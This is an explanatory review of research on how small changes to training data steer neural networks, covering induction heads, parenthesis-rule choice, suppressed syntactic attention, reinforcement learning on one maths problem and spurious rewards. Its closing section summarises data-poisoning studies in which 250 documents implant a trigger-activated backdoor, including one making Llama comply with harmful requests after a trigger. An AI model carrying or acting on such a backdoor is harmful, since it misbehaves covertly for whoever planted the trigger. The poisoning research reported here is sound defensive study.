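For induction heads, choosing data by a simple rule about repeated pairs had much the same effect as choosing it by susceptibilities. Wang and Murfet used about 500 times as much computation to calculate the susceptibilities as to train the network. Susceptibilities would be more useful for abilities whose relevant data nobody can describe in advance.

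### Removing or repeating a tenth of the examples

Chen, Luo and Pan (2026), in *Mechanistic Data Attribution*, changed far less of the data. They ranked training examples with an influence function, which estimates how a measurement f would change if one example z counted slightly more:

I(z) = −∇fᵀ H⁻¹ ∇ℓ(z)

Here f measures how strongly one induction head promotes the correct token in repeated random sequences, ℓ(z) is the loss on training example z, and H is the matrix of second derivatives of the total loss. Giving z more weight moves the minimum of the loss in the direction −H⁻¹∇ℓ(z), and multiplying this shift by the gradient of f gives the change in f. Chen and colleagues applied the formula only to the chosen head's weights and approximated H. The formula also assumes that training has reached a minimum, which isn't true while a head is forming, so they had to test the ranking by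 retraining.

The experiments used four Pythia models with 14 to 160 million weights. For each model, the researchers ranked the 0.8 to 1.2 million training examples from the period when its strongest induction head forms. In one set of runs, they ignored the gradients of roughly the top tenth. In another, they inserted a second copy of these examples at a single point in training. The selected examples make up less than 0.1% of a full Pythia training run.

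Removing the examples delayed or weakened the induction head, and duplicating them made it form sooner. Removing or duplicating the same number of random examples had almost no effect. The results for previous-token heads were similar. Removal and duplication led to similar final scores, so they mainly affected when the heads formed.

The most influential examples are highly repetitive, and many would look like rubbish to a human reader. They include files with long encoded strings, mathematical markup, database rows and sequences such as "AczgAczgAczg". The top tenth accounts for up to half of the total positive influence. Repetition is only part of the explanation. Chen and colleagues also inserted control examples with the same repeated pairs and triples of tokens and a similar mix of sources, and these had a weaker effect.

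A language model, DeepSeek-V3, then extracted about 900 patterns from the 2,000 most influential examples for the smallest Pythia model and wrote programs to generate new text with the same structure. The table gives the head's score at the end of the period studied.

| Model | Synthetic examples added | Relative to examples in the period | Score without them | Score with them | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
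| 14M | 100,000 | 9.8% | 0.432 | 0.485 | 12.3% |
| 31M | 20,000 | 1.6% | 0.472 | 0.523 | 10.8% |
| 70M | 20,000 | 2.0% | 0.304 | 0.352 | 15.8% |
| 160M | 10,000 | 1.2% | 0.508 | 0.558 | 9.8% |

Patterns from the 160M model's own examples raised its score by 2.6%, less than patterns from the 14M model did. A small network can therefore help find useful data for one more than ten times its size.

The gains are modest when measured in training steps. In the 14M model, the score normally rises from about 0.1 to 0.43 between steps 1,200 and 2,000. At that average rate, the gain of 0.053 corresponds to about 130 steps. The 100,000 added examples fill about 98 steps, so if they came on top of the normal training, the net saving was only about 30 steps. The 160M model needed only about ten steps' worth of added examples.

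### Steady accumulation

Chen and colleagues conclude that no special group of examples triggers the transition. In their account, useful examples accumulate steadily until the head forms, and the most influential ones shorten the wait. Several results from the 14M model support this:

- Influential examples were about equally common in every 100-step interval they examined.
- When they replaced the influential examples in steps 1,400 to 1,500 with influential ones from earlier or later in training, the replacements worked better than random examples.
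- The head continued to develop even when they ignored 95% of the examples in the period.
- Extra natural examples had more effect when spread over steps 900 to 1,400 than when inserted all at once after step 900.

The even spread of influential examples is weak evidence about the mechanism, because Pythia's training data come in random order and the examples would be evenly spread whatever the mechanism. Nucleation also needs only enough ordinary molecules to meet by chance, not a special molecule.

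The last result is more informative. If the circuit had to pass a critical size, adding examples in a burst should help more than spreading them out, because a circuit below that size would shrink between additions. But spreading out natural examples worked better at all four amounts tested, from 12,500 to 100,000, and larger amounts had larger effects. This looks like ordinary learning, but it isn't decisive because, as Chen and colleagues point out, a burst of unusual text can disrupt training in other ways.

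Small numbers of synthetic examples also worked better when spread out, but large numbers worked better in a burst, which Chen and colleagues do not explain. Synthetic examples outperformed natural ones up to 50,000 examples, but natural ones were better at 100,000. They attribute the reversal at 100,000 to the limited variety of text that a fixed set of patterns can produce.

The number of training tokens needed for onset depends on batch size, although Chen and colleagues describe it as a critical number. Ignoring 95% of the examples makes each batch a twentieth of its normal size, so if the number of tokens were fixed, onset would take 20 times as many steps. Aoyama and colleagues' formula gives only about three times as many steps for such a batch, or about a seventh of the usual number of tokens. Onset probably depends on the accumulated effect of repeated updates to the weights, as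 at a saddle point.

### Copy snippets and few-shot performance

Sabry and Belz (2025), in *Induction Signatures Are Not Enough*, trained models with 0.13, 0.5 and 1 billion weights on natural text mixed with snippets designed purely for copying. In their method, Bi-Induct, each snippet is 20 random tokens, a space and the same 20 tokens again. The probability of inserting a snippet before each natural example fell steadily from 50% at the start of training to zero at the end.

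The probability averages 25%, so there was one 41-token snippet for every four natural examples of up to 1,024 tokens each. Snippets therefore made up about 1% of all tokens (41 of 4,137), or more if many documents were short. Copying can predict only the second half of a snippet, about 0.5% of all tokens. Şahin and colleagues found that copying can already predict about 30% of ordinary text, so the snippets added little to the overall reward for copying.

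Snippets made up a much larger share of the examples than of the tokens, at one example in five. Sabry and Belz kept the sequence length and the number of training steps fixed, so the snippets may have displaced far more natural text than their token count suggests. This could partly explain why the models became worse at predicting ordinary text. Perplexity, a measure of uncertainty about the next token, was 25.8 instead of 21.8 in the smallest model and 14.9 instead of 14.1 in the largest.

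Sabry and Belz report that the snippets reliably increased induction activity, but their results are mixed. In the two smaller models, the snippets led to slightly more induction heads, and these appeared in earlier layers. In the largest model, counting only the strongest heads in each layer, 12 had a positive score with ordinary text and six with the snippets. Sabry and Belz measured only finished models, so their results don't show whether the snippets made the heads form sooner.

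The snippets did not reliably improve performance on few-shot tasks, where the prompt contains a few worked examples. On 14 standard benchmarks, the best snippet model's average score was within 0.3 points of the ordinary model's at every size. On 19 simpler tasks, such as choosing or capitalising a word, the models performed about equally at the two smaller sizes, but the largest did better when trained only on natural text.

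To find out how much the models relied on their induction heads, Sabry and Belz switched off the strongest one in every layer. For comparison, they switched off the same number of randomly chosen heads. The table shows the relative change in the average score on the 19 simpler tasks.

| Model | Natural text, induction heads off | Natural text, random heads off | Copy snippets, induction heads off | Copy snippets, random heads off |
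|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.13B | −22.6% | +17.0% | −4.9% | +7.3% |
| 0.5B | −14.6% | −4.2% | −10.3% | +3.8% |
| 1B | −19.5% | −4.0% | −14.5% | −2.6% |

The models trained on natural text lost more performance, so they depended more on a few heads. The snippets may have produced spare heads that could take over. The figures for the smallest model are noisy, since switching off random heads improved its performance by 17%, which should not happen.

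Sabry and Belz also tried snippets whose second half was in reverse order. Heads for backward copying hardly developed, and none scored above about 0.04 in any model. Backward copying is seldom useful in ordinary text, so the rest of the training data would have done little to reinforce it. However, the snippets had almost disappeared by the end of training, so a weak ability could have formed earlier and faded.

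Chen and colleagues, by contrast, found that in-context learning rose and fell with the induction heads. They measured it as the difference in loss between tokens near the start of a text and the 500th token. Şahin and colleagues showed that a similar measure mostly reflects copying. When they used only tokens that a model could not predict by copying, the sudden improvement disappeared, and models with and without the reward for repetition scored about the same.

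Şahin and colleagues also tested 34 few-shot tasks that require an answer from outside the prompt, such as naming a country's capital after seeing other countries and their capitals. The ordinary model averaged 20.6% and the one without the reward 19.5%. When the researchers excluded worked examples that happened to contain the right answer, which a model could copy, the ordinary model scored 15.1% and the other 22.1%. A model can therefore learn to use worked examples without the usual sudden formation of induction heads.

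### Delay or prevention

Removing repetition prevented most induction heads from forming in two of these studies but only delayed them in the experiments of Chen and colleagues. The difference comes largely from how long the removal lasted. Wang and Murfet kept copying from improving the model's predictions throughout training, as did Şahin and colleagues, so training never reinforced the circuit. Chen and colleagues removed examples only around the time when induction heads normally form.

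The experiments also removed different amounts of repetition. The examples that Chen and colleagues removed accounted for at most about half of the positive influence, so copying still improved prediction on the remaining data. This resembles making a solution less supersaturated, which delays crystallization, whereas removing nearly all the benefit of copying resembles diluting the solution below saturation, where crystals can't form. If the remaining repetition is reliable enough, removing the same tenth throughout training would probably still only delay the heads.

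Nobody seems to have varied how long repeated pairs are ignored while keeping the amount ignored fixed. Researchers could ignore all repeated pairs for the first 5,000, 10,000 or 15,000 steps and then restore them. If the heads then formed equally fast every time, ignoring the pairs would only have delayed them. If the heads took longer to form after a later restoration, that would mean the network had settled into a state from which the circuit is harder to reach.

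### Ending the dose early

One of the five tests for nucleation is whether a structure keeps growing after the seed is removed. Wang and Murfet suggest that changing the data briefly might be enough to produce a structure, because training on ordinary text could finish forming it once the weights have moved far enough towards it. They did not test this, since they re-weighted the data throughout training.

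The burst that Chen and colleagues used comes closer. They inserted 100,000 influential natural examples into the 14M model's training after step 900, enough for about 98 steps, and the induction head's score rose mainly after step 1,200. The head formed sooner than it did after a burst of random examples, so the network kept some of the progress after the extra examples ended. But a network at a saddle would also keep a head start, and the head would have formed on ordinary text anyway.

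In *What Survives the Reset*, Fittschen, Messner and colleagues (2026) trained a model with 127 million weights on one kind of text, reset its vocabulary and the weights tied to it, and then trained it only on new English text. After 10 million words of this second stage, the best models that had started with English had 45% lower perplexity than models without a first stage. Starting with German lowered it by 35%, and starting with Turkish by 37%, so most of the benefit did not come from knowledge of English.

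Most of this advantage came from the induction circuit. Fittschen and colleagues continued training the same first-stage model three times, with different initialisation seeds and data orders. Induction heads appeared in nearly the same places each time, and the heads common to all three runs were those from the first stage. When they started from an untrained model instead, 12 different induction heads formed across the three runs, with no overlap.

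Fittschen and colleagues then copied parts of the circuit into an untrained model and measured the benefit after 30 million words of training. The first layer, two previous-token heads and four induction heads together gave 79% of the full benefit. The first layer alone gave 14%, and the six heads alone gave 15%. The first layer and the previous-token heads gave 64%, so the circuit was very useful even without its induction heads. A version they built by hand, without copying any trained weights, gave the full benefit.

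The advantage did not last, because the other models formed their own induction circuits after 15 to 30 million words. By 300 million words, starting with English lowered perplexity by only about 1%. This is consistent with the seed making the transition happen earlier without changing the final state.

The first stage was large, however. The model that supplied the circuit had trained on 100 million words, more than three times the length of the second stage in the copying experiment, and its circuit was already complete. First stages of only 1 million words made the later model worse, raising perplexity by 24 to 51% after 10 and 30 million words of the second stage. The cause is unknown, and the comparison with crystals does not explain it, because a seed crystal below the critical size would simply dissolve.

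Nobody seems to have briefly added copy snippets to a network's training data, removed them at different stages of the induction heads' growth, and tracked what happened next. Ordinary text is a poor setting for this experiment because induction heads form on it early, without added snippets. The artificial text of Aoyama and colleagues would be better, with repetition just reliable enough for the heads to form slowly. Researchers could add snippets until the best head's prefix-matching score reached 0.05, 0.1, 0.2 or 0.4, and then remove them. Finding a score below which the heads consistently faded would be the first direct evidence that this circuit has a critical size.

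## Parentheses: which of two rules a network learns

Whether and how soon induction heads form depends on how useful repetition in the training text is for prediction. Training data can also influence which of two solutions a network reaches when both fit the data perfectly. Li, Kaufmann and colleagues (2025) studied this in *Can Interpretation Predict Behavior on Unseen Data?*, using small transformers that label strings of parentheses as true or false.

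Two rules fit the labels. Under the counting rule, a string is true if it has as many opening as closing parentheses. The nesting rule also requires that, reading from left to right, the closing ones never outnumber the opening ones.

| String | Counting rule | Nesting rule | Use |
|---|---|---|---|
| `(())` | true | true | training |
| `(()(` | false | false | training |
| `))((` | true | false | held out |

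The training set contained 200,000 different strings of up to 40 parentheses, half of them labelled true, and each network trained on the whole set five times. Li and colleagues tested the networks on 1,000 held-out strings of the kind in the last row and scored the answers by the nesting rule, so a network that counts gets 0% and one that checks nesting gets 100%. Every network labelled at least 99% of ordinary test strings correctly, but those strings cannot show which rule a network learned.

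### How the runs divide

Li and colleagues trained 270 networks, varying the number of layers, the number of attention heads and the strength of weight decay. They varied the starting weights and the data order separately, combining five sets of starting weights with three data orders for every setting.

| Layers | Networks | Held-out accuracy of exactly 0% | Held-out accuracy of 90% or more |
|---|---|---|---|
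| 1 | 90 | 61 | 0 |
| 2 | 90 | 0 | 15 |
| 3 | 90 | 5 | 13 |

One-layer networks never learned nesting, two-layer networks tended to learn it, and three-layer networks were the most divided between the two rules. Only three of the 270 networks rejected every held-out string. Another 18, all with one layer and no weight decay, applied a cruder rule to the held-out strings, labeling a string true if it began with an opening parenthesis.

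With the same settings and training strings, changing only the random starting weights shifted held-out accuracy by more than 90 percentage points in the most extreme case. Changing only the data order had effects of similar size.

Li and colleagues conclude that networks follow one systematic rule or another instead of a blend. Their counts fit this only loosely, since roughly half of the networks ended between 10% and 90% and did not use the first-symbol rule. Networks that settled on the nesting rule often did so long after they had fitted the training strings, as in grokking. Only 53% of all networks settled near either rule before training ended.

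Attention patterns partly predict which rule a network learns. In some networks, a head's attention separates positions where closing parentheses outnumber opening ones from other positions, even on ordinary strings. Among networks with two or three layers, 96% of those with such a head scored above 50% on the held-out strings. But the head may not be what applies the rule, because in networks with the more common type of these heads, forcing all attention to be uniform made the answers follow nesting more closely.

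A similar choice arises in English grammar. To turn "The dog that can't swim can run" into a question, a network has to move the main verb's "can" to the front. A network that always moves the first auxiliary would produce "Can't the dog that swim can run?" Qin, Saphra and Alvarez-Melis (2024), in *Sometimes I am a Tree*, trained transformers on questions that fit both rules and on sentences that the network only had to copy, using 50 initialisation seeds for each dataset. None of the 50 runs learned the correct rule when no copied sentence had a clause inside its subject, such as "that can't swim", but most runs learned it when every copied sentence had one.

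With mixed sentence types, such as 10% without the inner clause, some stable runs scored 0% and others 100%, while the unstable runs swung back and forth during training. The copied sentences thus changed how likely the network was to learn each rule, though they never showed which auxiliary to move.

### Strings that make one rule costlier

Wang and Murfet tried to change these odds for parentheses by calculation. Both rules fit the training data, so the loss terms in their free energies are equal, and only the local learning coefficient λ, which is lower for simpler solutions, separates them. The free-energy formula then gives the odds of nesting against counting after n examples as roughly

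n^(λ_count − λ_nest)

With 200,000 examples, a difference of one in λ would favour the simpler rule by 200,000 to one. Training evidently does not follow these odds, because networks with the same settings end up with different rules. The formula may still be right that a lower λ favours a rule, in which case data that raise λ for one rule should make networks learn the other more often.

To find such data, Wang and Murfet measured susceptibilities, this time for each rule's λ instead of for single attention heads. Let χ_nest be the change in λ_nest when a string counts slightly more in training, and χ_count the corresponding change in λ_count. If these two sets of numbers are uncorrelated across strings and equally large overall, the smallest change in the data that favours nesting gives each string extra weight in proportion to

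χ_count − χ_nest

The opposite sign favours counting. They measured 1,024 random training strings on 30 of the networks that Li and colleagues had trained, then compared the three networks with the highest held-out accuracy with the three with the lowest. Two recognisable kinds of string stood out:

- "Almost nested" strings are correctly nested except for two extra closing parentheses at the end, as in `(())))`. They were expected to make nesting costlier.
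- "Almost equal" strings have two parentheses too many of one kind, and closing parentheses are ahead for much of the string, as in `))()`. They were expected to make counting costlier.

Both rules label all these strings false, so a network can't learn from either kind which rule is right. Wang and Murfet generated new strings of each kind, replaced randomly chosen false strings with them, and trained 100 networks on each dataset, using ten sets of starting weights and ten data orders.

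| | Original data | "Almost nested" added | "Almost equal" added |
|---|---|---|---|
| New strings | none | 18,300 | 19,000 |
| Copies of each | – | 2 | 4 |
| False strings removed | – | 36,600 | 67,100 |
| Share of the new dataset | – | 18% | about 36% |
| Mean held-out accuracy | 0.310 | 0.004 | 0.497 |

On the original data, most networks counted and some checked nesting. With the "almost nested" strings, all 100 counted. The "almost equal" strings shifted the networks toward checking nesting, but less completely. The figures reported for that dataset do not quite match, because four copies of 19,000 strings add 76,000 strings, while only 67,100 were removed. Either the dataset grew by about 9,000 strings or one of the figures is wrong.

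The original data contained about 500 "almost nested" strings by chance, so the additions made them roughly 70 times as common. It also contained about 3,700 "almost equal" strings, which became roughly 20 times as common. Wang and Murfet suggest that this difference in rarity explains why the "almost nested" strings had the stronger effect.

Repetition may also have contributed. Each "almost equal" string appeared four times in every pass through the data, and Charton and Kempe found that repeating even random examples can change what a network learns. A dataset with equally many random false strings, repeated just as often, would separate the effect of repetition from the effect of the "almost equal" strings themselves.

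### The right result for the wrong reason

Wang and Murfet tested the explanation by measuring λ on the new datasets in 15 of the original networks. As planned, the "almost nested" strings raised λ in networks that checked nesting and left it nearly unchanged in networks that counted.

λ fell in all the networks, and most in those that checked nesting, even though the "almost equal" strings should have raised it in the networks that counted. Checking nesting therefore became more common because it had become easier, not because counting had become harder.

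The strings themselves suggest a reason, though it is a conjecture made in hindsight. An "almost equal" string can break the nesting rule early and for a long stretch, so a network that checks nesting has many chances to reject it, whereas in an "almost nested" string the violation comes only in the last two characters. The susceptibilities did not predict the effect.

Wang and Murfet suspect that the method's small-change approximation broke down, because these changes replaced about a fifth to a third of the dataset. Susceptibilities can then predict the wrong direction of change for one rule's λ even when the difference between the rules moves as intended. An experiment with 200, 2,000 and 20,000 added strings could show where the approximation fails. It would also show whether the share of networks that count parentheses rises smoothly or jumps at some critical amount, which testing only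 one amount of each kind cannot show.

### How far the comparison with crystal forms goes

Chance influences which of the two rules a network learns, as it influences which of two polymorphs forms. The added strings change the loss landscape so that one rule becomes simpler relative to the other. They are more like a different solvent, or the revealed labels that made the political division of blogs the better solution, than like a seed crystal, because they contain no piece of either rule. They also stay in the data throughout training, so the experiment cannot show whether a network would keep the favoured rule without them.

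A closer imitation of seeding would add the "almost nested" strings during the first of the five passes and then return to the original data. If nearly all the networks still counted at the end, the brief change would have had a lasting effect on which rule they learned. They may not, because nesting appears late in many ordinary runs, so a network that counts early may still switch to nesting.

### The same method on a reward model

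*Patterning in Practice* (Wang, Donoway and Murfet, 2026) applied the method to a reward model with 9 billion weights. A reward model scores answers, and developers use the scores to train chatbots. It learns from pairs of answers in which one is marked as better. The answer marked as better is often also longer or more elaborately formatted, so a preference for style fits much of the data just as well as a preference for content.

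The researchers reweighted every pair to reduce the model's reliance on style. On test pairs where the wrong answer had the more elaborate style, accuracy rose from 42.4% to 56.6%. When the correct answer was the more elaborate one, accuracy fell from 87.6% to 73.6%. When both answers had the same style, accuracy barely changed, from 70.6% to 69.1%. The new weights made the model rely less on style but did not make it better at judging content.

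The same data weights also reduced the bias in models of the same family with 2 billion and 27 billion parameters. One side effect was lower accuracy on harmless requests that a chatbot should answer, which Wang and colleagues traced largely to a small class of training pairs. The method can therefore work at a practical scale, although it again re-weighted the whole dataset throughout training.

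### Suppressing syntactic attention

An earlier experiment briefly changed the loss instead of the data. In *Sudden Drops in the Loss*, Chen, Shwartz-Ziv and colleagues (2023) trained BERT-Base, a larger version of BERT-Small. Its loss normally drops steeply between steps 20,000 and 30,000. Syntactic heads, which follow grammatical links, form at the start of this drop. Soon afterwards, the model becomes much better at telling grammatical sentences from ungrammatical ones.

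To control these heads, the researchers added a term to the loss:

L + c Σ γ(i, j)

The sum covers all pairs of grammatically linked words, and γ(i, j) is the strongest attention any head directs between the two words, added over both directions. A positive c penalises syntactic attention and a negative c rewards it. The table gives averages over three runs.

| Syntactic attention | Loss at step 100,000 | Grammar test | Loss at step 300,000 | Grammar test |
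|---|---|---|---|---|
| Left alone | 1.77 | 74% | 1.55 | 75% |
| Penalised for 3,000 steps | 1.75 | 75% | 1.55 | 76% |
| Penalised throughout | 2.02 | 67% | 1.76 | 62% |
| Rewarded throughout | 2.39 | 74% | 2.17 | 77% |

Under a constant penalty, a different drop in the loss began at about step 6,000, much earlier than usual. The model was then learning to predict words from distant context and attending less to nearby words. This strategy helped early in training but was later a poor substitute for syntactic heads.

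The effect of a temporary penalty depended on when it ended. After a penalty lasting 3,000 steps, syntactic heads formed sooner and more strongly than in ordinary training. Ending the penalty at about step 6,000, while the alternative strategy was forming, gave the worst models. After longer penalties, syntactic heads never formed suddenly, even though the loss and the data were back to normal. Comparing models 50,000 steps after each penalty ended showed the same pattern, so a shorter time without the penalty does not explain it.

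This is some of the best evidence so far that a network's state can depend on its history, as in hysteresis. With the same data and loss, models with different histories used different strategies. The result does not establish a barrier, because a very slow return to syntactic heads would look similar in runs of this length. The learning rate also rose until step 10,000, so models released from suppression at steps 3,000 and 6,000 differed in learning rate as well as in how long they had been suppressed.

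By step 300,000, the quality advantage of the briefly suppressed models was no longer statistically significant, although their predictions still differed from those of ordinary models slightly more than ordinary runs differ from each other. Shuffling the words of each sentence for the first 3,000 steps could test whether data can have the same effect as suppression, since it would remove most of the benefit of syntactic attention.

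Aoyama and Wilcox (2025), in *Language Models Grow Less Humanlike beyond Phase Transition*, later used the same kind of penalty on small GPT-2 models, along with one against induction heads. They measured how well the probability a model assigns to each word predicts how long people take to read it. The fit to reading times improves early in training and then worsens, even as the model gets better at predicting text. In most of their reading data, the turning point came around when specialised heads form. Switching off single heads in trained models had mixed effects, but suppressing the heads during training reduced the later decline. Aoyama and Wilcox conclude that the formation of the heads changes what the model learns afterwards, and that the heads do not cause the decline directly.

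## Small datasets in large language models

Suppressing syntactic attention for 3,000 steps changed how soon BERT formed its syntactic heads. In larger language models, researchers have reported strong effects from even smaller interventions, including training on a single maths problem. These effects are harder to interpret because a small dataset may teach a model a new ability or may only change how often it uses one it already had. For example, a model that starts answering in German after fine-tuning (further training on a small dataset) could already write German before it.

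It also matters whether an effect depends on the number of added examples or their share of the data. An effect that appears at a fixed number of examples, whatever the size of the dataset, would fit a critical size, while one that appears at a fixed share would fit a change in driving force.

### Brackets before English

In *Between Circuits and Chomsky*, Hu, Petty and colleagues (2025) trained transformers briefly on strings of brackets and then on ordinary English web text. In the most useful strings, every opening bracket has a closing partner, but pairs of different kinds may cross, as in `([{])}`. A model with a billion weights that trained first on about 30 million tokens of these strings needed 1.10 billion tokens in total to reach a loss that otherwise took 1.63 billion. Each bracket token therefore replaced about 17 tokens of web text.

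The effect depended on the structure of the strings. Training first on random strings left the model worse off than skipping the first phase. Strings that matched only the frequencies of single tokens, pairs or triples in the bracket data helped less than the bracket data itself. Strings that repeated themselves did not help at any length, which fits the mixed results with synthetic copy snippets.

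After the English phase, the model also kept using the attention heads it had developed for brackets. Hu and colleagues tested this in a smaller model by switching off half of its heads. It performed much better when they kept the heads that had mattered most for brackets than when they kept a random half.

This lasting benefit is not by itself a sign of nucleation, and Hu and colleagues report a faster fall in loss, not a sudden transition. They tried four doses on the smaller model, from 30 to 260 million tokens. For the crossing brackets, the smallest dose worked best and larger ones helped less. A critical size could only appear below the smallest dose they tried.

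About 30 million tokens helped both models, although this was under 5% of the smaller model's training and 2% of the larger one's. This is weak evidence that the number of tokens matters more than their share of training, because nobody tested which amount works best in the larger model. The advantage may be temporary, since the larger model was trained on less than a tenth of the 20 tokens per weight that a common rule recommends. In experiments by Fittschen and colleagues, a similar early advantage had almost disappeared by the end of a longer run.

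### Practice at checking and backtracking

Many developers improve a trained language model with reinforcement learning. The model writes several responses to each question, a program scores them, and training makes the high-scoring responses more likely. In maths, the score is often 1 for a correct final answer and 0 for a wrong one.

*Cognitive Behaviors that Enable Self-Improving Reasoners* (Gandhi, Chakravarthy and colleagues, 2025) applied this method to two models with about three billion weights each, Qwen-2.5-3B and Llama-3.2-3B. The task was Countdown, a game in which the player combines given numbers to reach a target, such as making 32 from 25, 30, 3 and 4 with (30 − 25 + 3) × 4. Both models started with similarly low scores. After 250 training steps, Qwen solved about 60% of the puzzles and Llama about 30%. From around step 30, Qwen's responses became longer and more accurate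 as it increasingly checked its results and abandoned attempts that were not working, both of which Llama rarely did.

The researchers then fine-tuned Llama for five passes over 1,000 worked examples that contained these habits, before reinforcement learning. Llama now matched or exceeded Qwen. Examples with wrong final answers worked just as well, as long as they included the checking and backtracking. Examples with empty or meaningless reasoning of the same length left Llama at 30 to 35%, so longer responses alone did not explain the gain.

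This is the closest parallel to a seed crystal in a large language model. The examples were removed before reinforcement learning, and the reward for correct answers was the same with or without them. Backtracking and checking became more frequent during reinforcement learning. The result also depended on the structure of the examples. Examples with empty reasoning acted somewhat like an inhibitor on Qwen, which stopped exploring the useful habits.

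A barrier is not needed to explain any of this, though. Suppose that a response includes backtracking with probability p, and that this raises the expected reward by Δ. In the simplest form of reinforcement learning, p then changes at the rate

dp/dt = Δp²(1 − p)²

The time p takes to reach 50% is about 108/Δ if it starts at 1%, but only 13/Δ if it starts at 10%. A rare habit grows very slowly because few responses contain it, even though the reward never has to fall along the way.

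Chance matters when the habit is extremely rare. With 256 questions per step and four responses to each, a run of 250 steps produces 256,000 responses. A habit with a probability of one in a million would probably never appear, so training could not reinforce it. The wait for its first appearance would be random, like the wait for a nucleus to form. Gandhi and colleagues tested only one number of worked examples, so their results cannot show whether a critical size exists. Repeating the experiment several times each with 10, 30, 100 and 300 examples would show whether runs divide into those that improve sharply and those that plateau.

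Changing the pretraining text had the same effect. The researchers selected maths documents that contained the useful habits and had another model rewrite them as 8.3 million tokens of questions with reasoning and answers. Llama matched Qwen after training on this text and then on Countdown. An equal amount of maths text without the habits helped little.

### Training on one problem

Wang, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning in Large Language Models with One Training Example*, trained Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B on a single maths problem. Its accuracy on MATH500, a set of 500 competition problems, rose from 36.0% to 73.6%, the same accuracy as training on 1,209 problems gave.

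The problem did not have to be hard, and the answer used to assign rewards did not even have to be right. A problem about finding the speed of the wind on a sail worked about equally well. The model already gave the correct answer to one decimal place, 12.7, in 57.8% of its attempts, but the rewarded answer was 12.8.

A single problem is a small dataset, but it made up all of the training, and the model wrote 1,024 responses to it at every step. These varied responses supplied most of the information. Before step 100, the model was already solving the problem almost every time. Its test accuracy kept improving slowly for more than a thousand steps afterwards, even once its reasoning about the training problem had turned into multilingual gibberish.

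Wang and colleagues argue that this late improvement differs from grokking, despite looking like it, because removing weight decay had almost no effect. That argument is incomplete, since Power and colleagues also saw grokking without weight decay. A better reason to distinguish the two is that test accuracy rose from the start, so there was no long plateau.

Much of the gain came from better formatting. Before training, the model put its final answer in the required box in only about 60% of its responses, and often repeated itself until it ran out of space. Rewarding any boxed answer, right or wrong, raised accuracy to about 65%. Rewarding the correct answer to the sail problem added another 7 points. Showing the model this problem with a worked solution in the prompt, without any training, raised its accuracy to 59.0%. The same kind of prompt raised the accuracy of the larger Qwen2.5-Math-7B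 from 51.0% to 75.4%, compared with 79.2% after training. Chandak, Goel and Prabhu argue that reinforcement learning should at least beat such prompting before anyone credits it with better reasoning.

The gain also depended on the model. Training on the single problem raised Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct's score only from 40.8% to 45.8%. Training on all 1,209 problems raised it only to 43.2%, so using a single problem was not what limited the gain.

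A follow-up, *One Sample to Rule Them All* (2026), reports that training on one well-chosen maths problem also improved results in physics, chemistry and biology. A synthetic problem that combined several subjects worked better than single natural ones. These gains across subjects make it less likely that the model learned a specific piece of mathematics, and more likely that training changed how it used its existing knowledge.

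### Rewards that carry no information

*Spurious Rewards* (Shao, Li and colleagues, 2025) tested this interpretation by replacing the correct rewards with much worse ones. Qwen2.5-Math-7B started at 49.4% on the same 500 problems.

| What earned a reward | Gain in percentage points |
|---|---|
| The correct answer | 29.1 |
| The model's own most common answer | 27.1 |
| The correct answer, with one training problem | 26.0 |
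| A particular wrong answer | 24.1 |
| Chance, with a probability of one half | 21.4 |
| Any answer in a box | 13.8 |

Random rewards contain no information about mathematics, so the ability must have come from earlier training. Llama and OLMo2 models mostly gained nothing from random or wrong rewards, and some got worse. Training on one problem also often failed to improve these models.

Shao and colleagues trace part of the 21.4-point gain to the model writing more of its solutions as computer code, which it cannot run. The share of responses with code rose from 65% before training to over 90% afterwards. Responses with code were right 60.9% of the time, and those without it 28.0%. If these two accuracy rates stayed the same, a rise from 65% to 90% would add about 8 points, and using code every time would add 11.5. The switch to code can therefore explain at most about half of the gain,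 unless the responses within each group also improved.

Researchers still dispute how random rewards can strengthen any habit. A later version of *Spurious Rewards* attributes the effect to clipping, a rule in the training algorithm that limits how far an update can change a token's probability. If the limit is 20%, a token with a probability of 0.01 reaches it at 0.012, but a token with a probability of 0.9 would reach it only at 1.08, which is impossible. Clipping therefore blocks more of the increases for rare tokens, so random updates no longer cancel out and the model's common habits become more common.

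*Reasoning or Memorization?* (2025) attributes the gains to leaked test questions instead. On newly made problems, only correct rewards produced steady improvement. *Checking the Checkers* (2026), which reviews the dispute, reports that when given the first 60% of the text of each MATH500 problem, Qwen2.5-Math-7B could reproduce the rest for 54.6% of the problems, compared with 3.8% for Llama-3.1-8B. *Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026) describes changes inside the network that switch it from reasoning to recalling memorised answers.

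Leaked questions may not be the whole explanation either. *Exploration vs Exploitation* (2025) studied random rewards using training problems not among Qwen's listed sources, and found that clipping mainly makes responses less varied. *Checking the Checkers* also cites gains in other model families, as well as calculations in which the effect of clipping is too small to matter, and leaves the question open.

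In all these explanations, the starting model matters more than the reward. *Probe with Participation Trophies* (2026) uses random rewards to measure how much performance a model can reach without any feedback on correctness. When the researchers trained two starting models on identical responses with identical random rewards, one changed more than the other. When they replaced the questions with random tokens, the outcome depended strongly on whether the tokens came with an instruction to solve a maths problem.

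Many different particles can start crystals in a strongly supersaturated solution, so the success of one doesn't show that it had a special structure. Similarly, the success of training Qwen on one maths problem is better evidence about Qwen than about the problem. Unlike the solution, however, these models were not in a metastable state with a barrier to overcome, because their accuracy rose within the first 50 steps under most rewards. Llama on Countdown is a better candidate for seeding, because it stalled without help and improved only when given examples with the right structure.

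### Two hundred and fifty documents

Data poisoning experiments measure more carefully how much data it takes to change a model's behavior. In a poisoning attack, someone adds documents to the training data so that the model misbehaves only when its input contains a trigger phrase. This hidden response is called a backdoor.

Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, trained 72 models from scratch, with 600 million to 13 billion weights, to test a backdoor that makes a model produce gibberish after a trigger. The backdoor worked at every size with 250 poisoned documents, but not with 100. The 250 documents made up 0.0035% of the training tokens for the smallest models and 0.00016% for the largest, which were trained on more than 20 times as much clean text. Halving or doubling the clean text for the two smaller sizes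 made little difference.

This effect therefore depends on the number of poisoned examples rather than their share of the training data. The same was true when Souly and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to comply with harmful requests after a trigger. Raising the amount of clean data from 1,000 to 100,000 examples barely changed the number of poisoned examples needed.

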